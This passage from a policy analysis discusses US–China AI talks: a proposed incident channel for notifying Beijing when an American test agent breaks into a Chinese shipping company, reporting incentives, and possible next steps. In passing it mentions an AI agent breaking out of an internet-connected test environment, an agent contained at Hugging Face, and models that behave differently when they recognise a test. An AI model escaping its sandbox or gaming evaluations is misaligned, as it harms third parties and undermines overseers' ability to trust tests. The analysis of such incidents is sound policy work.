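The line about responsibility is the most valuable to Beijing. Elmgren and Koh want to keep attribution out of the channel. That makes sense for accusations against the other side, but a government should still be able to describe its own part in an incident.

Beijing would need to know that the message was genuine. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, so a telephone call is weak proof. Officials could exchange digital keys in person, much as the embassies once delivered coding tapes, and sign every message with them. A signature proves who sent the message but not that it is true, so Chinese technicians could compare the addresses and times it lists with the shipping company's own records.

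China's first reply could simply confirm that the message had arrived, but even this may be difficult. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Americans before the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The two governments could agree in advance to let duty officers acknowledge a notice and ask technical questions without first seeking permission.

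China's domestic response might go more smoothly. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes an emergency system that has assigned responsibilities within China since the early 2000s, and last year's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The Cyberspace Administration could tell the shipping company which machines to check, and could warn other users of the same software.

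Anthropic could also contact the shipping company directly, which might be the quickest option. OpenAI called in September for secure links between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But a company's email would not assure Beijing that the American government was uninvolved.

Over the following weeks, Washington would correct any mistakes in its notice and explain what had gone wrong. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren call for a standing body to review incidents and develop shared definitions. In this case, the review would find that a test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. Chinese laboratories could then check their own test environments for the same mistake, with almost no burden on either side.

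### Is it worth reporting?

The main benefit of reporting for the American government is a lower risk that China retaliates for an attack nobody ordered. The government would also have a better claim to a warning when a Chinese model caused trouble. The drawbacks include embarrassment, a possible demand for compensation and an admission that Chinese state media could quote for years.

A warning is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it causes. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that Beijing finds the break-in by itself and takes it for an attack, and that this would do the United States 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units. A warning that removed 80% of that risk would prevent 8 units, so Washington should send it if the embarrassment would do only 3 units of harm.

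In a crisis, a misunderstanding is more likely and would do more harm. Suppose the chance is 30% and the harm is 200 units, for an expected harm of 60. If Beijing has stopped believing anything Washington says, a warning might remove only 5% of the risk, reducing expected harm by 3. Washington would then stay silent, because the embarrassment of giving the warning now counts as 6 units of harm. If earlier notices had proved accurate and a new one could still remove half the risk, it would reduce expected harm by 30. A channel's value in a crisis therefore depends mostly on how both sides have used it beforehand.

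Companies have weaker reasons to report. A company such as Anthropic would bear much of the embarrassment, while everyone would benefit from avoiding a confrontation. Governments could help by keeping companies' names out of notices or by promising that a prompt report will not count against them in court. But Al-Sayed worries that even without these protections, a channel between states would hide failures for which developers should answer.

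China might know little about an accident caused by one of its own models. Its best-known models are open-weight, so a developer in Hangzhou may have no logs of what a user in another country did with one. American companies run most of their models on their own servers and can see much more. In the early years, most notices would probably go from Washington to Beijing, which members of Congress might not like. Elmgren and Koh also expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part. They argue that neither side can bargain this way if both feel roughly equally at risk, but the two sides may not feel that way while nearly all the publicised accidents involve American models.

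### Weaknesses, lies and silence

A warning can show a rival where to attack. If a model found an unknown flaw in software that both countries use, telling Beijing could let Chinese hackers exploit it before American companies fixed it. The two governments can reduce this danger by describing an incident's effects before its methods and by letting the software's maker fix the flaw first. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. In the Ningbo case, the victim could already find much of the evidence on its own machines, so the notice would reveal little. A warning about an accident inside an American laboratory would reveal far more, and governments will probably send few of those.

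The suspicion has some basis. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued AI talks partly for what they reveal about Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read the same report, which gives them a reason to disclose less.

A government could also use the channel to lie. It might order a cyberattack and blame a runaway agent, or send a false alert to make the other side look in the wrong place. The Moscow hotline did not prevent lying. When President Jimmy Carter used it in 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited his troops, a claim Carter called "obviously false".

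Carter could say so because he had other evidence, and the recipient of an AI notice would need some too. Requiring every notice to include technical traces would make lying harder, since a false story would have to match the victim's records. But the requirement would not expose a state that used a real commercial agent for a deliberate attack, because the traces might look the same as those from an accident. Governments should therefore treat a notice as one piece of evidence and keep investigating. Even a doubtful notice could delay retaliation for a few hours, which may be long enough to learn more.

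The more serious problem is that one side may stop responding. China-US Focus published an assessment that an AI hotline is "of questionable value" because of the trouble with earlier lines. To address this, Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, which they consider less exposed to political shocks than armed forces, and keep it in regular use. But after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended civilian talks on climate change and drugs as well as military ones. It also cancelled the maritime safety meetings on which Godek and Elmgren model their proposal, and these did not resume until 2024. Using civilian agencies may help a little, but the evidence is weak.

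Civilians would also be the wrong people to handle some accidents. Baptista and Chen reported that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a separate military hotline, because one country's automatic cyber defences could provoke the other's before any human understood what had happened. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a planned memorandum on military crisis communications, which could provide for such a hotline. The civilian and military lines would need a way to pass messages to each other, since nobody may know in the first hour whether an intruder is a company's test agent or a weapon.

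Regular use is the more convincing remedy. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for a habit of talking before an emergency, and the Incidents at Sea meetings show that such a habit can survive years of poor relations. The two governments could begin with a daily test message and a monthly call between technicians about minor accidents. If Beijing stopped answering during a dispute over Taiwan, Washington would know within a day and could look for another way to reach Beijing before it had a warning to send.

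## What more could a leaders' meeting achieve?

Technicians could settle most of the open questions about the incident channel in a few working sessions, but Chinese technicians are unlikely to hold those sessions without Xi's approval. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings values even a limited official dialogue because it gives Chinese officials a "green light from the top".

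### What presidents can do that officials can't

A president can give ministries a mandate and decide who attends talks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) attributes the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials. In July Brookings mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top committee, to this year's talks. It advised Washington to send someone of equal rank, along with technical experts. The presidents could avoid another mismatch by naming the agencies themselves, for example CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration of China.

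Presidents can also trade concessions across subjects. An official who works on AI testing can't offer lower tariffs in return for a concession, but Trump and Xi can. After they met in South Korea last year, Washington suspended its ownership rule and Beijing suspended its rare-earth rules. The two leaders can set deadlines too, since officials don't like to send a president into a meeting with nothing to announce. But deadlines are easy to miss, and neither government has confirmed that the AI exchange due in November took place.

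A leader's public commitment has value even when it changes no policy. Brookings points out that each side already had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of a nuclear launch, so the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was not a bargain. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Still, a leader who has made such a commitment in public will find it awkward to reverse.

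### What they can't do

Presidents are badly placed to settle technical terms. After Shenzhen, Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report in B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). Officials can't write a rule from that answer, though nobody expects two heads of state to choose a compute threshold.

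Trump can't bind Congress. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and members of Congress can attach new chip controls to a defence bill that he would find hard to veto. Summit statements don't legally bind American companies, although the order against Anthropic's models showed how much pressure his administration can apply. His term ends in January 2029, and his successor could drop almost anything he had agreed short of a treaty. Xi has no term limit and no legislature that defies him, so his promises may last longer, but outsiders have fewer ways to check whether his ministries are keeping them.

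Even a very good conversation between leaders may produce no progress. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Expect Ahead of Next Week's Trump-Xi Summit*, an American who attended Barack Obama's 2013 meeting with Xi at Sunnylands, California, recalls a rare, fairly unscripted discussion of the most important issues, but also "the early innings of a strategic deadlock".

### Three steps within reach

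The table lists seven possible next steps, from easiest to hardest, each with a sign that outsiders or the two governments could use to recognise success.

| Step | Sign that it had worked |
|---|---|
| A written text on military AI | Both governments publish the same sentence |
| An exchange of testing methods | Technical experts meet regularly, and a laboratory changes a test as a result |
| Joint work against terrorists and criminals | One government acts on the other's information |
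| Protection of model weights from theft | Both adopt a security standard, and neither finds the other's agents inside its laboratories |
| Common practice on open-weight releases | A developer holds back weights after a bad test result |
| Notice of very large training runs | Notices arrive beforehand and fit what each side can see for itself |
| Limits on AI that improves itself | Companies in both countries stop or slow a project they would have continued |

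For military AI, the two governments could publish the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen. Washington would get Chinese confirmation of it, and Xi would give up little. Agreement would be harder if either government wanted the text to forbid something useful. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he sees no other military capability where both countries would give up the advantages of AI. Only the narrowest of Bessent's versions would probably avoid this objection, because commanders want to authorise major operations themselves anyway.

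Exchanging testing methods is almost as easy, and probably more useful. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the results of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks similar to his own company's. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggests two subjects that matter more after this summer: how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes that contain them.

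Officials on both sides will worry about revealing too much. Singer would let them discuss how to organise "red teams", the testers who try to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts testers use to extract sensitive data or specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into models. He also wants AI companies to advise the American delegation, since they know best which details are sensitive. This seems workable, though companies also have commercial reasons to call things sensitive.

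The United States and China most clearly share an interest in working against terrorists and criminals. Bessent said in September that later talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains why Beijing might agree. Chinese officials first treated Anthropic's Mythos as hype, then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

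Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the Chinese case for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). According to the center's Chinese version of the essay, the earliest results are expected on misuse. The essay proposes that the two governments agree which critical infrastructure to protect and draw up a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI cyber activities. It also cites reports that Zhipu AI's open-weight Chinese model helped to contain OpenAI's agent at Hugging Face.

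The main obstacle is that each government suspects the other of hacking it, and information that helps catch a criminal may also help a state hacker. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, wants Washington to consider including China in defensive cooperation. Brookings reports that Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to find and fix software flaws had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that the company had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. The two governments could start smaller by exchanging the names of fraud groups or warnings about a particular attack.

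### Four harder steps

Both countries would suffer if a criminal group stole the weights of a frontier model, but each also has reason to want the other's weights. Washington accuses Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so China has less to protect and would gain less from a ban on theft.

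Obama and Xi tried something similar in 2015, when they agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Chinese intrusions seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A promise not to steal model weights would be harder to keep, because the weights have military as well as commercial value. A modest exchange on how to keep third parties out of laboratories is more realistic.

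Shared US–China practice on open-weight releases would directly address Bessent's worry about non-state actors. Some analysts read Xi's July speech in Shanghai as a hint that China might restrict such models if they became a security problem, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But Chinese companies rely on open weights to win users abroad, and Brookings warns that Beijing would see American pressure as an attempt to hold them back. The American position is also inconsistent, because the administration would be asking Beijing for a restriction it has not adopted itself. It encourages open models at home and exempted Chinese ones from its unpublished testing framework.

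Brookings suggests joint US–China research on making safeguards in open-weight models harder to remove, an unsolved problem that matters to both countries. Success would give the two governments less to argue about, and even if the research failed, they might at least agree on which test results should stop a model's release.

Advance notice of very large training runs has a good precedent. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. There is less reason for such notices in AI, because a training run wouldn't be mistaken for an attack. But over time they would make each government less likely to imagine a secret project and speed up its own. Companies would object to telling a rival's government when their next model was coming. Washington would also need to know about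 the runs in its own country. A 2023 order by Biden required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Limits on AI that improves itself would be the most valuable step if their supporters are right about the danger, but also the hardest to agree on. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter in which AI developers warned about automated research and asked Washington to support international efforts to "pace" it. In September the heads of both companies announced they were slowing some of their own work, ABC News reported, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. On 8 September Bessent had rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

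The Center for American Progress finds some hope in that sentence, since Chinese cooperation would remove the stated objection. It also argues that cooperation would serve Beijing's own interests, because the Communist Party thinks it can control Chinese laboratories but not an American one that rushes out a dangerous model. That is plausible, but a party that fears American carelessness may simply want stronger Chinese models. The governments would also have to define self-improvement when AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and find a way to check what happens inside those laboratories.

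The leaders could start by agreeing on what counts as a danger. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said any talks should distinguish "genuine" security threats from mere technological competition, and the Center for American Progress would begin with that distinction. It suggests that American officials open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions. It also wants both countries to publish their research on keeping models under control, and thinks this would benefit Americans even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese models would become safer. But some of this research also makes models more useful, so companies may not want to publish all of it.

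### Chips for safety?

Some people think the two presidents could reach the harder steps if Washington eased its chip controls in exchange for safety commitments from Beijing. According to The Wire China, the writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that the controls have failed and that the two countries should negotiate on AI safety as the superpowers did on nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) treats chips as the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity.

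Most of the American analysts who favour talks reject the trade. Singer says Washington should refuse it in 2026 as it did in 2024, and Brookings wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue altogether. McGuire objects that China would use the chips to catch up and might then break its promises. This is a strong objection to selling hardware, because the United States couldn't take the chips back if China did so.

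China may not want the trade much either. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) inferred from the Beijing meeting that easing the controls was no longer a top priority for Chinese leaders. Fudan cites a report that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Those chips, up to 750,000 in total, would have over one and a half times the computing power of all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make this year, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. According to Fudan, this is because Beijing dislikes the American revenue share and fears that testing in the United States would allow tampering. Fudan also says China won't accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, and attaching safety duties to the chips would add another condition.

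Lee notes that Chinese AI companies still want the computing power and that the reluctance comes from security officials. A better offer, such as Nvidia's newest chips or the tools to make memory chips, might change Beijing's mind, but those are the items Congress least wants sold to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that hardware controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI, which also limits what Beijing would concede to have them lifted.

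If the presidents want a trade, rented computing power would suit it better than exported chips. The US Commerce Department could make a data centre's licence under the November rule conditional on the customer's testing and security, and withdraw it after a violation. Beijing would dislike relying on computing power that Washington could cut off, so the offer would probably appeal more to a few companies than to the Chinese government.

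### Do the talks help China catch up?

Sceptics worry that Beijing will use repeated meetings to delay American action. The Council on Foreign Relations' *At the Trump-Xi Summit, China Will Have the Upper Hand* warns that Beijing may "manage" Trump by persuading him to put off competitive steps. The long pause in additions to the Entity List is some evidence for this, but the remote-access rule shows that the talks have not stopped every new control.

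McGuire wants narrow safety talks combined with much tighter controls. He estimates that China is eight months behind and that closing the loopholes could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. He argues that if China were far behind and afraid of American models, it would accept limits in return for even modest American limits, and would comply for fear of getting caught.

His own evidence points to a weakness in his plan. He says Chinese strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. A wider American lead would give them more reason to think so, and the United States would have less reason to limit itself if it were two years ahead. The Soviet Union was in a position similar to China's when it rejected the Baruch Plan. He is more convincing when he says that the present talks won't change Beijing's priorities by themselves.

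The risk of leaking knowledge depends on the subject. Chan would begin with incidents that are already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, prefers standards and guidelines to arms control, according to China Daily. Neither approach would require a laboratory to reveal much. Detailed work on biological tests or model security would be riskier, which is another reason to do it later.

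Talks can also become a substitute for action. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Different Objectives, Same Photo Op* says of the Beijing meeting that "the visit itself is the achievement", since it let both governments claim stability without dealing with the causes of instability. An AI dialogue could be used in the same way. Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, which Brookings endorses, reduces this danger. Each government would adopt whatever precautions it thought sensible and tell the other about them, without waiting for a concession.

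Supporters' main argument for talks doesn't depend on China being trustworthy. A columnist in the Jewish World Review wants each side to learn enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about those fears, that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for reckless acceleration. The benefit is modest, but the talks require little from either side, and ministries that have never discussed AI testing would struggle to negotiate a serious agreement after a disaster.

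### What unofficial talks have achieved

Experts and former officials have been building that experience for years in "Track II" talks, where they don't speak for their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that the talks have been sustained by mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that participants could explore problems before either government had a settled position. The talks also produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts as part of a research network that grew while official cooperation broke down.

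Scientists have their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose founders include Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At their fifth meeting, in London, they called on states to recognise the common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Another group, organised by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner, held its eighth meeting on the digital economy in October 2025 and recorded its points of agreement. Other talks, known as "Track 1.5", include serving officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that one held in Beijing on 25 August 2026 had AI on the agenda.

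These meetings can survive bad relations, but it is harder to show that they change what governments do. The nuclear statement of 2024 resembles ideas that such experts had discussed, but officials could have reached it without them. Most of the favourable accounts of the meetings come from their organisers. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a year in which experts and companies kept talking while the governments concentrated on chips. Xiao's essay sensibly concludes that the remaining obstacles to work on misuse are more political than technical. Only the presidents can tell officials to use the material the experts have prepared.

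### Miami

The G20 summit takes place on 14 and 15 December. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said in Florida that Xi would attend. Their foreign ministers, Marco Rubio and Wang Yi, had discussed the visit by telephone on 12 November, according to Varela's *Xi Jinping asistirá en diciembre a la Cumbre del G20 en Miami*. The American hosts cut back the G20's agenda months ago, and Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) cited sources who saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

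The Miami meeting comes only 25 days after Shenzhen, too soon to draft anything difficult. The presidents could still publish a common sentence on military AI, announce that the incident channel is open, and name the people who will lead the next session of the SI Dialogue. In October, Sheehan hoped that the November session would produce a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, and Chan considered both feasible. If neither government can report progress on these in Miami, the September promises will start to look unlikely to be kept, like the second Geneva session, which never took place.

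Trade is the most obvious threat to the talks. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain a trade truce that expires in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists an unfinished tariff deal, the new chip controls and changing politics in Washington among the dangers. Because the same officials handle both trade and AI, a collapse of the truce could interrupt the AI talks just when each side is most suspicious of the other.

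Chip controls could cause a break even if the truce holds. A researcher quoted in the Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (2026) thought in May that Beijing tolerated existing controls partly because it expected no sudden, sweeping new ones. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen despite the remote-access rule, so that rule evidently wasn't enough to cause a break. The MATCH Act, which could cut Chinese factories off from foreign machines and repairs, would test Beijing's tolerance more, and Trump can't promise Xi that Congress will reject it.
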